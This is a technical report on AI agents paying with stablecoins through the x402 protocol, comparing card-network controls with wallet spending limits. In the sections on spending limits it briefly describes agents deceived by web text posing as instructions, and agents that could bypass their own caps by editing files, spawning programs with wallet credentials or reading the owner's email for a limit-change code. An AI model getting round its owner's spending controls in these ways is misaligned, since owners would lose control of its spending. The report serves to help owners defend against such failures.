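# Stablecoin and HTTP 402 payments by AI agents: which spending controls survive outside the card networks

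## Which controls does a card payment carry, and what does a stablecoin payment leave out?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, now including payments, without a person approving each one. An agent that needs a weather record or a page of search results can buy it from a web server on the spot. It usually pays with a stablecoin, a blockchain token meant to hold a fixed value, most often one US dollar. The most common method is x402, an open protocol from the American crypto company Coinbase. *Introducing x402* (Reppel, Dalal and Kim, 2025) announced it in May 2025 as a way to put a payment inside an ordinary web request, using the long-unused status code 402 ("Payment Required"). *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of over 150 million transactions worth over $40 million in total, or roughly 27 cents each.

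Stablecoin payments run outside the card networks, so they are not covered by the controls that banks and networks have added to cards over decades. Here, "brake" means any control that can slow, cap or stop an agent's payments.

An agent comparing suppliers for a shop owner might need a single record from a data company that charges one cent for it. If the agent pays by card, the request goes through the seller's bank and a card network to the card issuer (the bank that gave the owner the card), which approves or refuses it within seconds. The money moves days later, and the owner can still dispute the charge after that. If the agent pays in stablecoins, its wallet signs a short message, and a facilitator (a service that checks x402 payments for sellers) submits it to the blockchain. The payment is final within seconds, and no bank reviews it or can reverse it.

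### Following the card payment

The owner can limit the card before the agent uses it. According to Stripe's *Pricing built for businesses of all sizes*, a business that gives out cards through Stripe, a large payment processor, can attach "spending limits and custom rules" to them and change the rules at any time. Stripe also has a narrower tool for agents. Its guide for sellers, *Machine payments*, describes a grant that lets the agent use the customer's card with a particular seller, with a usage limit and an expiry date.

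The card issuer then decides whether to approve the payment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024), the seller's processor captures the card details and forwards them to the seller's bank, which sends them over the network to the card issuer. The issuer checks the account for sufficient funds and signs of fraud, then approves or declines. (On American Express, one company acts as the seller's bank, the network and the card issuer.) The issuer's check is the strongest control in the chain because it applies to each payment and happens before the seller has handed anything over. However, the issuer knows very little about the task the payment is for.

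Card networks carry a category code that marks each seller's line of business. A company can use these codes to give its staff cards that do not work at casinos. Category blocks can also keep an agent from buying from a type of seller, but they can do little to control what it buys from a permitted one. For example, a cloud provider has much the same code whatever a customer runs on its machines.

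The seller had to pass a check before it could take cards. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires the seller's bank to verify the business and its principal owners, screen them for sanctions, confirm that the business is legal where it operates, assign the category code, and look the seller up in a shared database of sellers that other banks have dropped. Some trades, including online gambling and adult content, need extra registration and monitoring. A bank that fails to correct faults in this work can owe Mastercard up to $100,000 for each 30-day period, with a maximum of $500,000 in twelve months. Those sums are small for a large bank. The stronger motive is probably that if a customer wins a dispute, the seller's bank pays first and must then collect from the seller.

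Once a seller is trading, Mastercard requires its bank to monitor it with real-time or near-real-time alerts for signs such as unusual volume, falling approval rates, and repeated requests for the same amount or on the same account. Trained staff must analyse the alerts within 24 hours and act against fraud within 72 hours, and the bank must be able to halt all authorisations in a major attack. An agent that bought the same one-cent item four thousand times in an afternoon could well set off several of these alerts, even if it was doing what its owner wanted.

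The controls on a card payment continue after the money has moved between the banks, which takes one to three business days. A cardholder who never received what they paid for can complain to the card issuer, which investigates and, if it finds against the seller, takes the money back through the seller's bank. This is called a chargeback. According to the Congressional Research Service, a bank that expects many chargebacks against a seller typically holds part of the seller's takings in reserve until the time for disputes has passed. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (Visa, 2026), so a great many contested payments get past the earlier checks. The remedy is out of proportion to a one-cent purchase, because Stripe charges the seller $15 for a disputed payment, 1,500 times the price (Kriss and Aebischer, *Stripe Fees*).

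Disputes also affect whether a seller can keep taking card payments. Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026) reported that Visa enrols a seller in a monitoring programme when its ratio of fraud reports and disputes to sales passes 1.5%, and holds sellers' banks to stricter thresholds of 0.5% and 0.7%. A bank that drops a seller for one of the reasons on Mastercard's list must enter it in the shared database, MATCH Pro. The entry serves as a warning, but Mastercard expressly allows another bank to take on a listed seller.

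### The same cent in stablecoins

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies and update by shared rules, so no single company can rewrite an entry. Each account, called an address, has a private key, a long secret number that lets anyone who holds it sign payments from that address. The blockchain accepts any valid signature without checking who made it.

A wallet is the software that keeps the key and signs with it. The company that runs a hosted wallet can refuse to sign a payment. With a self-custodied wallet, the user or the agent holds the key, so no company can refuse to sign.

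A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written whenever someone sends it a valid instruction. Most stablecoins are smart contracts that keep a table of addresses and balances, with rules about who may change it. The stablecoin issuer is the company that creates and redeems the tokens. Circle issues USDC, the token used most often in x402 payments. Unlike ordinary holders, Circle can freeze an address so that its tokens cannot move.

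To make the one-cent payment, the agent signs a message that contains its own address, the seller's address, the amount and a time limit. The message has no field for a business name or category code. The facilitator checks that the signature is valid, the recipient is correct and the amount is sufficient. These checks protect the seller from a bad payment, but they don't protect the agent's owner from a bad seller or anyone else from the agent.

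Wang and colleagues find two large differences between this and a card payment. First, a blockchain payment is effectively irreversible once it has gone through, with no chargeback or similar way to undo it. This benefits sellers, because customers can't take the money back weeks later. Second, nobody extends credit, so the seller has no card issuer's guarantee between checking the payment and collecting it.

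Losing the chargeback also weakens the incentive to vet sellers. Banks vet sellers partly because card payments can be reversed, so a dishonest seller can cost them money. Without chargebacks, the facilitator loses no money when a seller takes a cent and delivers rubbish, so only law, reputation or its own policy gives it a reason to vet sellers.

A payment company can still add controls for its own customers. For example, a seller that takes x402 payments through Stripe needs a Stripe account and Stripe's approval for stablecoin payments, and can issue refunds. But refunds are up to the seller, unlike chargebacks, which the card issuer decides. A seller who dislikes Stripe's terms can also use a different facilitator.

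### Why cards do not suit one-cent payments

Despite everything the card chain provides, its fees rule out cards for agents' small purchases. Stripe's *Pricing built for any business model* lists card charges from 2.9% plus 30 cents, and Kriss and Aebischer give the same rate for online payments. On a one-cent sale, the fee would be 30.029 cents, which Stripe rounds to the nearest cent, so the seller would pay 30 cents, or thirty times the sale price.

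Stripe refuses dollar card charges under 50 cents to keep its fee from exceeding the charge, according to its *Supported currencies*. At the standard rate, the fee equals the charge at about 31 cents. The fee on a 50-cent sale is also about 31 cents, and it falls to 5% of the price only when the price reaches about $14.

A cheaper processor would not make one-cent card payments practical, because part of every card fee goes to the card issuer at a rate the network sets. The 2023 rates for large retailers that the Congressional Research Service collected all include a fixed ten cents, which is ten times the price of the record before any processor or network fees. The issuer's share pays for approving the transaction and bearing the risk of bad debt, among other things, so the fixed fee that rules out a one-cent payment partly pays for the controls.

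Sellers can spread the fixed fee over many requests by bundling them. The shop owner could buy $10 of credit by card, for a fee of 59 cents, and the agent could draw on it for a thousand requests. This works well for an agent that returns to the same seller every day, but badly for one that needs a single record from each of a hundred sellers. Each seller would want an account first, and opening accounts and entering payment details normally takes a person, as Stripe's guide points out. Bundling also weakens the card controls, because the card issuer approves one $10 purchase and sees none of the thousand requests.

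Blockchain fees are far lower. Reppel and colleagues put them at about one cent in May 2025, which would still have taken the whole price of the record. Wang and colleagues later studied 119 million x402-related transactions on Base (a blockchain that Coinbase started) and Solana, and found fees totaling just over $202,000, or about 0.17 cent per transaction. In x402, the facilitator pays these fees. At that level, a one-cent sale is workable, but a sale at a tenth of a cent loses money if it settles alone. Consistent with this, Stripe sets a minimum of 50 cents for an agent paying by card and 0.01 USDC for one paying in stablecoins, with an option to accumulate charges of fractions of a cent and settle them together.

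Low fees alone may not be enough for small online payments to catch on. In the second half of the 1990s, Digital Equipment Corporation developed Millicent for payments as small as a tenth of a cent, Carnegie Mellon University had a project called NetBill, and IBM planned a system for sales of one cent and up. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, worked on embedding payment requests in web error codes, an idea close to x402, but dropped the work. None of these efforts caught on. Overhead cannot fully explain these failures. The standard argument is that a processing cost of a few cents makes a one-cent price unworkable, but NetBill drew on prepaid accounts, which spread the overhead across many purchases.

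*Why Stripe’s Machine Payments Protocol Signals A Turning Point For Micropayments*, a 2026 commentary by the consultancy Forrester on a rival to x402, attributes thirty years of failed micropayments to one cause: people hesitate, resent the interruption and do mental accounting before each tiny purchase, and agents do none of this. Hesitation was not the only cause, since Forrester also mentions that earlier systems needed new wallets, browser extensions or private networks. But hesitation does help control spending, because a person who stops to wonder whether a page is worth a cent may decide not to buy it. When an agent pays, that check is missing unless the owner has set a limit beforehand.

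### Five questions for judging a brake

Card controls vary considerably in strength, as do the controls that remain for stablecoins. Five questions help compare them, with the card issuer's power to decline a payment as the example.

- Who can pull it? The card issuer, on its own judgement or under limits that the cardholder has set. It needs no court order and no agreement from the seller.
- What can they see? The account, the amount, the seller's name and its category, but normally not the item. An x402 facilitator has a different view. It may know nothing about the payer beyond an address, yet in the standard flow the seller sends it the web address of the thing on sale.
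- How fast does it act? Within seconds, before the seller delivers. Speed matters more with agents than with people, because an agent can make thousands of purchases before anyone reads an alert.
- Whom does it reach? One decline stops one payment, and closing the account stops every payment on that card. Neither touches a card from another bank.
- Can the agent go elsewhere? It can try another card, but a person or company must first have obtained that card from a bank, and four networks carry the vast majority of credit card payments. A single bank is therefore easy to avoid while the card system as a whole is not. That makes the system a choke point, a place that nearly all activity must pass through.

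MATCH Pro does worse on the same questions. It lists sellers, not buyers, and only after a bank has dropped them. A listed seller can still move to another bank that will accept it.

The table compares the card controls with what x402 and a wallet provide by themselves. Individual companies may add more.

| Card control | Who applies it | Direct equivalent in a stablecoin payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
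| Spending limit | Cardholder or card issuer | Yes, as a limit on the agent's wallet |
| Approval or decline of each payment | Card issuer | Partial: a hosted wallet can refuse to sign, a self-custodied wallet has no company to refuse |
| Fraud scoring | Card issuer, network and seller's bank | None; the facilitator checks only that the payment is valid |
| Category codes for sellers | Seller's bank assigns them, card issuer acts on them | None |
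| Vetting of sellers | Seller's bank | None |
| Reserve against disputes | Seller's bank | None |
| Chargeback | Card issuer, on the cardholder's complaint | None |
| Shared list of dropped sellers | Sellers' banks, through the network | None |

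## How does an x402 payment work, step by step?

An x402 payment consists of two web requests, one signature and one blockchain transaction. Different parties handle these parts and see different information, which determines where a spending control could apply. For example, an agent might buy a weather reading for 0.001 USDC, a tenth of a cent, on the Base blockchain.

### The request and the price

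The agent first asks for the reading with an ordinary web request and no payment. It may already know the web address or have found it through a facilitator, since some facilitators keep searchable directories of paid services.

The seller's server answers with status code 402 and a header named PAYMENT-REQUIRED. (A header is a labelled line that travels with a web message, apart from its content.) The header carries the seller's terms, which the version 2 specification of x402 defines:

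- The scheme, here "exact", which means a fixed price.
- The network, written "eip155:8453" for Base.
- The token, identified by the address of its smart contract. A seller asking for USDC gives the address of Circle's contract on Base.
- The amount, here 1000. USDC divides into millionths, so 1000 units make 0.001 USDC.
- The recipient, which is the seller's blockchain address.
- The time limit for completing the payment, 60 seconds in the specification's example.

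The reply also gives the web address of the item for sale. A seller can offer several sets of terms, such as the same price on Base and on Solana, and the agent's software picks one it can pay.

The agent can still decline to pay. Base's *Charge for an API* shows the buyer applying its spending policy at this point, before signing anything. The protocol doesn't require such a policy, and the specification puts "client-side budget management" outside its scope, so any cap has to come from the agent's software or its wallet.

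### What the agent signs

To accept the terms, the agent's wallet signs a message in a format set by Ethereum's *ERC-3009*, a standard for tokens on Ethereum and on blockchains that run the same kind of software, including Base. The USDC contract implements it. Anyone who presents a valid signed message to the contract causes the tokens to move, so the agent never has to submit a transaction itself. The message has six fields:

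- `from` is the agent's own address. The contract works out which address produced the signature and rejects the message if the two differ, so nobody can charge one customer for another's purchase.
- `to` is the seller's address. A facilitator can't redirect the money to itself, because changing the address invalidates the signature.
- `value` is the amount, 1000 units. Neither the seller nor the facilitator can take more.
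- `validAfter` is the time from which the contract will accept the message. It lets a payer sign now for a payment due later, and stops the recipient from collecting early. An x402 payment has to be valid on arrival, so the field does little work here.
- `validBefore` is the deadline. It stops the seller or the facilitator from keeping the message and cashing it weeks later, when the owner may have shut the agent down. The specification's example leaves a window of 65 seconds, and the one in Wang and colleagues leaves 106.
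- `nonce` is a random 32-byte number. The contract records it as used once the payment goes through, so nobody can cash the same message twice.

The signature also covers the token contract's address and the blockchain's ID number, so a message signed for USDC on Base can't be used on another blockchain or for another token.

These fields protect the payer well against the companies in the middle, but none of them describes the purchase. The URL of the weather reading is sent alongside the signed message and isn't covered by the signature. The blockchain records a transfer of 0.001 USDC from one address to another, but not what the money bought. If a web page tricks an agent into buying something useless, the agent's signature is still valid.

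The random nonce also affects spending limits. Many blockchain transactions carry sequential numbers and must go through in order. This Ethereum standard uses random numbers so that a payer can sign many messages at once without one holding up another. An agent can therefore sign payments for its whole balance before the first one settles. A spending limit needs to count each payment when the wallet signs it, because a count of settled payments would lag behind.

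The standard includes an optional function for cancelling a signed message before anyone uses it, but it gives the owner little control over x402 payments. Settlement takes about a second, so the owner would have almost no time to react. The cancellation also needs a signature from the same key as the payment, so if only the agent holds that key, the owner can't cancel unless the agent signs.

### The check, the work and the settlement

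The agent then repeats its request with the signed message in a header named PAYMENT-SIGNATURE. The seller's server forwards the message and the seller's terms to the facilitator. According to *Facilitator*, a page of x402's documentation, a server can check and submit payments itself, and the facilitator exists so that the server doesn't have to connect to a blockchain.

The specification gives the facilitator six things to confirm:

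1. The signature is valid.
2. The agent's address holds enough of the token.
3. The amount covers the price.
4. The current time falls inside the window.
5. The signed details match the seller's terms.
6. A simulated run of the transfer succeeds.

x402's *Exact Scheme*, the detailed rules for fixed-price payments, adds a check that the nonce is unused. All of this happens without touching the agent's money. Coinbase, which runs a large facilitator, aims to finish 95% of these checks on Base within 60 milliseconds, according to the FAQ published by Coinbase for developers.

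The specification also lists fifteen standard error codes for failed payments, covering faults such as insufficient funds, expired messages, mismatched recipients and unsupported networks. None covers a suspicious buyer, a disreputable seller or an unusual spending pattern. A facilitator can add its own grounds for refusal. Coinbase, for example, screens both addresses against US sanctions lists and risk signals, and returns its own code when it declines a payment.

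If the check succeeds, the seller does the work before collecting the money. For a weather reading, the work is a database lookup, but other services could need minutes of computing. Wang and colleagues explain that because settlement is final, the server triggers it only once the work has succeeded. The agent therefore doesn't pay for a reading that the server failed to produce.

The seller bears the risk in this sequence, because no card issuer guarantees payment while it works. A balance that was sufficient at the check may be gone a second later. Some servers release their product right after the check, while others wait for settlement. Several of the flaws that Wang and colleagues found depend on that choice.

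To settle the payment, the server sends the same message back to the facilitator, which wraps it in a transaction and submits it to Base. The USDC contract then checks the signature, time window and nonce itself. If the checks pass, it subtracts 1000 units from the agent's balance and adds them to the seller's. The facilitator never holds the money. Coinbase aims to complete this stage on Base within 900 milliseconds in 95% of cases.

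The server then sends the weather reading with status code 200 (success) and a PAYMENT-RESPONSE header containing the transaction's identifier. If settlement fails, the server sends another 402 with an error message.

Sometimes the facilitator has submitted the transaction but Base has not confirmed it in time. Coinbase warns that a buyer who signs a new payment at this point may pay twice. The nonce only prevents someone from reusing the same message, and a new message has a new nonce. An agent that retries whenever something goes wrong could therefore overspend even if everyone involved is honest.

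The transfer function in ERC-3009 doesn't check who is calling it, so a facilitator on Base can't reliably stop a payment by refusing it. The refusal doesn't invalidate the signed message, and until the deadline the seller could submit it directly or send it through another facilitator. The refusal stops the payment only if the seller tries neither, which is probably the case for a seller with a single facilitator and no blockchain connection of its own.

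### Why the buyer needs no account

A data company that bills its customers needs accounts so that it knows who used the service, how to charge them and whom to pursue if they don't pay. In x402 each request includes its own payment, so the seller has no debt to collect and needs only a valid signature from an address with enough money in it. Base's *Pay for services with x402* says that any agent with a funded wallet can pay any seller that uses the protocol, with no prior relationship.

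Without a sign-up form, the seller also loses a chance to ask for a name, a company or a reason. If it wants to turn away a particular customer, it has only a blockchain address to go by, and the address doesn't show whether a person, a business or an agent controls it.

Someone still has to fund the wallet with USDC, which Coinbase's FAQ calls "the honest limit" on what agents can do without help. Identifying the owner therefore depends on whoever supplied the funds rather than on the seller. That may be a company that has checked the owner's documents or another agent's customer.

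### Who pays the network fee

Every transaction on Base costs a small fee, called gas, which the sender pays in ether, Ethereum's own currency. An agent that submitted its own payments would need ether as well as USDC. ERC-3009 avoids this by letting the agent sign the payment while the facilitator sends the transaction and pays the gas.

If the facilitator recovers the cost at all, it does so from the seller. Coinbase gives each seller 1,000 free settlements a month and charges $0.001 for each one after that. It notes that a service priced at $0.001 earns nothing once the free settlements run out. The weather reading in the example is therefore profitable only for a seller with few customers or a cheaper facilitator.

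Coinbase bills only for successful settlements, so it gives up a tenth of a cent when it declines a payment. That is too little to tempt it into accepting a bad one. It is also too little to pay for human review, so any review a facilitator does at this price has to be automatic.

### Paying up to a maximum

A fixed price suits a weather reading, because the seller knows the cost beforehand, but not a service such as an AI model that charges by the length of its answer. For these cases, x402's *Payment Schemes* defines "upto", a scheme in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. In an example from Base, the buyer authorises $0.10 and the seller collects $0.04, the value of the resources used.

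An ERC-3009 message can't work this way because it fixes the exact amount. The "upto" scheme uses Permit2, a smart contract from the crypto exchange Uniswap that can move a holder's tokens once the holder has approved it. The buyer approves Permit2 once per token but must still sign each payment. The approval may cost the buyer gas, although facilitators cover it for some tokens.

The signature gives the owner a weaker guarantee under this scheme. *Coinbase x402*, Cantina's security audit of the contracts, notes that the buyer's signature covers the maximum, the destination and the time, but not the sum the seller finally charges. The audit rated a related weakness as low risk and recorded it as fixed, but the buyer still depends on the seller's measurement for any charge below the maximum.

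An owner should therefore treat the maximum as the amount at risk. Ten calls like the one in Base's example would probably cost $0.40, but they authorise the seller to take up to $1.00. If a wallet limit counted only the expected cost, the seller could take two and a half times the amount counted.

Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, lists "upto" only for Ethereum-compatible blockchains, while Coinbase's facilitator also offers it on Solana. A third scheme, "batch-settlement", is for buyers who make so many tiny payments that settling each one costs too much. The payments accumulate against a channel, a reusable arrangement between buyer and seller, and the seller settles them together. Coinbase withdrew its support for sellers using this scheme because its software could accept a buyer's payment without ever paying the seller.

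### How Solana differs

Base and Solana together carry about 97% of the x402 transactions that Wang and colleagues cite. The two web requests are the same on both chains, but the agent signs something different on each.

On Base, the agent signs a short instruction that anyone may submit. On Solana, it builds and signs a whole blockchain transaction that lists the facilitator as the fee payer. According to x402's *Exact Scheme* for Solana, the transaction is incomplete until the facilitator adds its own signature. The seller's 402 reply must include the facilitator's address so the agent can put it in the transaction.

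A facilitator's refusal is therefore more binding on Solana, where the transaction is void without the facilitator's signature and no one else can submit it. The refusal blocks only that attempt, though, because the seller can quote new terms naming a different facilitator and have the agent sign again, which software could do in seconds.

The facilitator also has more to inspect, since it is co-signing a transaction that a stranger wrote. The rules allow only three instructions in a fixed order: two that set the processing budget and one that transfers the tokens. The facilitator must check that the money isn't coming from its own account, that the budget is modest, and that the amount exactly matches the price. Every Solana transaction refers to a recent block and expires after about a minute, which replaces the deadline in the signed message.

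By default, these strict rules exclude some of the wallets best suited to limiting an agent's spending. Some Solana wallets are programs that can enforce rules such as a daily cap or a second signature. Their payments contain extra instructions, so the standard x402 software for Solana rejects them unless the facilitator turns on an additional mode of checking, according to x402's *Exact*.

### Version 2 and its reach beyond stablecoins

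*Introducing x402 V2* (Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson, 2025) announced the second and current version of the protocol on 11 December 2025. By then x402 had processed over 100 million payments. Coinbase has since handed the protocol to the x402 Foundation, which began operating in July 2026 with 40 member organisations (Linux Foundation, 2026).

For most users, the visible change was in naming. According to x402's *Migration Guide*, the header carrying the payment changed from X-PAYMENT to PAYMENT-SIGNATURE, and standard codes replaced plain network names such as "base". The seller's terms moved from the body of the 402 reply to a header, which leaves the body free for other content. Facilitators can still accept payments from version 1 software.

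Version 2 also lets a seller have the payment for each request sent to a different address. This helps marketplaces pay many suppliers, but makes it harder for an owner to limit the agent to a fixed list of approved addresses. Version 2 also laid the groundwork for customers to prove that they control a wallet that has already paid, so that they don't have to pay again for the same thing. A seller can use this to recognise a returning wallet without opening an account for it.

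The largest change in version 2, though sellers may never use it, is that it can describe payments outside blockchains. Reppel and colleagues write that facilitators for card networks and for ACH and SEPA, the American and European systems for bank transfers, would fit the same model. A bank would then back the payment and could refuse it. x402 payments today have no card issuer because they use stablecoins, and the web messages would work just as well with a bank involved.

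### Other protocols built on the 402 code

L402, from the Bitcoin company Lightning Labs, is older than x402. It uses Lightning, a network built on Bitcoin for small, fast payments. The server's 402 reply contains an access token and a Lightning invoice. Paying the invoice gives the payer a secret number, and the agent repeats its request with the token and that number as proof of payment.

Unlike in x402, the buyer therefore pays before the seller does any work, so the seller is safe and the buyer risks getting nothing. The seller can check the proof without a facilitator. Since the money is bitcoin, no stablecoin issuer can freeze it. A spending limit on the agent's wallet is the main control left from the x402 flow.

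The Machine Payments Protocol comes from Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain company that Stripe helped to start. API Evangelist, a site that tracks standards for web services, treats it and x402 as two ways to handle a machine's request for something that costs money. The protocol builds on a general method for requesting payment on the web, which *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026) sets out. That document is still a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards.

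Under the draft, the server answers with a 402 and a payment challenge, and the client repeats its request with proof of payment. If the proof is invalid or expired, the server sends a new challenge. If the payment is valid but the server's policy excludes the customer, the server replies with a 403. None of the four response types in the x402 specification covers that case, so an x402 seller can still turn a customer away but has to do so by its own means.

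According to Stripe's guide for sellers, the Machine Payments Protocol supports cards as well as stablecoins. If the agent pays by card, the card issuer can decline the payment. The protocol also supports sessions, in which a client deposits money once and then draws on it for many small requests. As with credit bought by card, a bank or wallet that approves the deposit doesn't approve each use. The choice of payment method therefore matters more for control than the choice of protocol.

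### Who could refuse

Under the x402 specification, a wallet, seller or facilitator can take part without anyone's approval. In that sense, Spark's *x402*, a guide from a payments vendor, is right that "the protocol has no gatekeepers," but several parties could still refuse an individual payment. The table follows the payment for the weather reading on Base.

| Step | Who could refuse | What they can see |
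| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent asks for the reading | Seller | The request and where it came from, but no payer's address |
| Seller quotes its terms | Agent, or spending rules in its software | Price, seller's address and what is on sale |
| Wallet signs | The company running a hosted wallet; no company if the wallet is self-custodied | Amount, seller's address and deadline |
| Facilitator checks the payment | Facilitator or seller | Both addresses, the amount and the web address of the reading |
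| Seller does the work | Seller | The request and the payer's address |
| Settlement | Facilitator, by not submitting; the USDC contract, if the message is invalid or expired, or if Circle has frozen either address | Facilitator: as at the check. Contract: only the signed message and its own records |
| Seller delivers the reading | Nobody; the seller can withhold the reading, but the money has moved | The settled transaction |

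## What can a spending limit on the agent's wallet stop?

A signed x402 message on Base can move money without further action by the owner. A spending limit therefore has to work before the wallet signs, or inside a smart contract that controls the tokens. An owner can put the limit in the program that runs the agent, in a hosted wallet, or in a contract. Where the limit sits determines who can raise it and whether it still holds after someone tricks the agent or steals its credentials.

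A spending limit may have to stop either a deceived agent or a thief. A deceived agent still runs its owner's software but acts on false information, such as web page text written to look like an instruction or a manipulated listing in a directory of paid services. A thief who has the wallet's key doesn't need the agent or its software.

### Limits in the agent's own code

Coinbase's software kit for x402 buyers can check each price before asking the wallet for a signature, according to Coinbase's *x402 in the CDP SDK*. A developer can set a cap per payment, a rolling cap over a period such as 24 hours, and lists of permitted seller addresses, tokens and networks. The kit can also send alerts when spending reaches 80% and 95% of the cap. All these checks run "client-side", meaning in the same program as the agent.

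The running total has to include payments that haven't settled yet. According to Coinbase's *Client configuration*, the software reserves the amount before paying, then confirms or releases it once the result is known. If the result stays unclear, the reservation stands, so errors lead to underspending. This also helps when a slow settlement leads to a double payment, which can happen, because the first attempt still counts against the cap.

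By default the software keeps its spending total in the memory of one running program, so a restart sets it back to zero, and a second copy of the program keeps a separate count. With a $50 daily cap, a program that crashed and restarted every hour could spend $1,200 a day, and ten copies running at once could spend $500. Developers can avoid this by connecting a database that keeps the total, as Base's *Call a paid service* recommends. It also recommends keeping the wallet's rules independent of anything the seller's reply tells the agent to do.

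Coinbase's *SpendControls* warns that a per-payment cap set for one token leaves payments in every other token uncapped. If the developer names no token, the cap applies to raw units, which differ in value between tokens. Ten thousand units are worth one cent in USDC but $100 in a dollar token with two decimal places. A list of permitted tokens closes both gaps.

Anyone who can edit the program or its settings can raise these limits, and that may include the agent. An agent that can only request payments will stay under the cap even when deceived. But many agents write and run code, and one that can change its own files or start another program with the same wallet credentials could bypass the check. Coinbase's *Pay for Service* describes a command-line wallet in which the maximum price is an optional setting on the command that the agent itself runs. This setting guards against an unexpectedly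 high price, but it doesn't stop an agent that has decided to pay it.

Some agent software assesses the risk of a payment as well as its amount. ElizaOS, a framework for building crypto agents, scores the risk of proposed transactions and blocks those below a trust threshold, according to *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025). This could catch a suspicious one-cent payment, which no spending cap would. But the check is still part of the agent's software, so it has the same weakness.

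These limits don't work against a stolen key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes the authority to pay on a blockchain as a bearer asset, because whoever holds the key controls the money. Romandini and colleagues point out that crypto agents often need access to their users' private keys. If the same machine stores the key and enforces the limit, an intruder there can take the key and bypass the limit.

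### Hosted wallets that refuse to sign

With a hosted wallet, the agent never holds the key. It sends a request to a company's servers, which check it against the owner's rules and then sign or refuse. Some of these products, including wallets from Coinbase and MetaMask, carry the label "self-custody". This report counts those two as hosted because their keys stay on protected servers that can decline to sign.

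Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, released such a service in August 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* describes how it connects agents to wallets from Coinbase or Privy, Stripe's wallet service. Each payment belongs to a "session" with an expiry time and, optionally, a maximum spend. Before signing a payment, the service rejects it if it would exceed the session's budget. AWS built this check because an agent may mistake a seller's reply for permission to spend, or may pay twice after a retry. The check is a fixed rule on AWS's servers, so its result doesn't depend on the AI model's reasoning.

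A session budget limits spending in one session, so the owner has to limit the number of sessions separately. AWS's *AgentCore payments quick start* uses an example budget of $5 for 60 minutes. If the budget runs out, the guide suggests creating a new session with a longer expiry or a higher limit, and its command-line tool can create sessions automatically. The agent's total spending limit therefore depends on who may open sessions. HKU SPACE's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a repost of an AWS article, includes separation of permissions among its guardrails. An owner can use it to let the agent spend within a session but not open one.

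Fireblocks, which runs wallets for businesses, describes its limits in *x402 agent spending controls*. Its x402 agent has no spending cap in its code, so the limits are rules on Fireblocks' servers. These rules can cap each payment, cap the total per hour or day, restrict where money goes, and require a person's approval above a set amount. They hold even if an intruder takes over the machine the agent runs on. Fireblocks also advises requiring two people to approve any change to the rules, so that one stolen login can't loosen them.

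The simplest limit is the wallet's balance. An agent can't spend $21 from a wallet that holds $20, even if every spending rule fails, so Fireblocks recommends keeping the balance small and refilling it on a schedule. The size and timing of the refills then limit total spending. If someone instead tops the wallet up to $20 whenever it runs low, total spending has no fixed limit.

Circle offers caps per transaction, day, week and month on its wallets for agents, and its example sets them at $100, $500, $2,000 and $5,000. An agent spending $500 every day would reach the weekly cap on the fourth day and the monthly cap in the third week. To change a limit, the owner enters a code that Circle emails to the address linked to the agent's session. The code protects the owner only if the agent can't read that mailbox, and reading email is a common job for agents.

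MetaMask limits spending over a rolling 24 hours and asks the owner to approve any transaction that would exceed the limit. According to MetaMask's *Trading modes*, switching to the looser mode needs the owner's approval, while switching back to the stricter one takes effect at once. This is sensible, since an agent that tightens its own limits does little harm. Cobo, another wallet company, goes further by fixing the limits for a task once the agreement covering it takes effect, according to Cobo's *Spend limits*.

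MetaMask's limit may not count x402 payments. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* says that the calculation currently leaves out signatures, such as Permit2, and that tracking can be imprecise for transactions that don't go through MetaMask's own servers. An x402 payment on Base is a signature that a facilitator submits, so both exceptions seem to apply. Coinbase's *Policy Engine* can accept or reject signing requests by destination, value and network, but its sample value limits cover transactions that the wallet sends, so an owner would also need a rule that covers signed messages. Before relying on any daily cap, an owner can make a few small x402 payments and check that the total rises.

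If a limit counts x402 payments, it caps how much a deceived agent can lose, but the agent can still waste the whole budget because each payment looks normal to the service that signs it. The limit also works against a thief who steals the agent's login, since the service still checks every request the thief makes. Coinbase's *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* says its rules hold even after someone steals the credentials. An intruder with an administrator's login is more dangerous because they can change the rules.

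Requiring a person to approve each payment is stricter than a spending limit. Base's *x402 payments* describes a tool for AI assistants in which the user must approve and sign every paid request. Base says this makes the tool better suited to larger purchases. At ten seconds per approval, a person would need almost 14 hours to approve $50 of one-cent requests.

### What happens if the owner sets nothing

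Many owners will never open the settings, so defaults matter as much as features. One of Coinbase's x402 payment functions limits each payment to 0.1 USDC by default but has no setting for total spending. AWS's *Create a payment session* lists the budget as optional and uses $100 in its examples. human.tech's wallet service for agents starts new accounts with no limit, and its *Policy Controls* recommends $50 a day for real money.

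| Tool | If the owner sets nothing |
| --- | --- |
| Coinbase's payment function | 0.1 USDC per payment, with no cap on the total |
| Coinbase's spend controls | No limit |
| AWS's payment session | An expiry time, but no budget |
| MetaMask's hosted wallet in its stricter mode | The first transaction prompts the owner to choose a 24-hour limit |
| human.tech's wallet | No limit, but every transaction needs approval if the owner has turned on two-factor authentication |

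The spending limits in tutorials are only examples, but developers often copy them, and they differ widely. One AWS guide uses $5 an hour and another uses $100 an hour.

### Limits written into a smart contract

A smart contract can enforce a spending limit without relying on a company to refuse payments. The oldest form is the token allowance. The owner authorizes another address to withdraw up to a set amount, and the token's contract subtracts each withdrawal until nothing is left. An ordinary allowance has no daily reset or expiry date. Many applications also request an unlimited allowance to avoid asking again, which removes the protection. In Coinbase's kit, the "upto" scheme in x402 has the buyer approve Permit2 for the largest number the token contract can hold, so only the message the buyer signs limits each payment.

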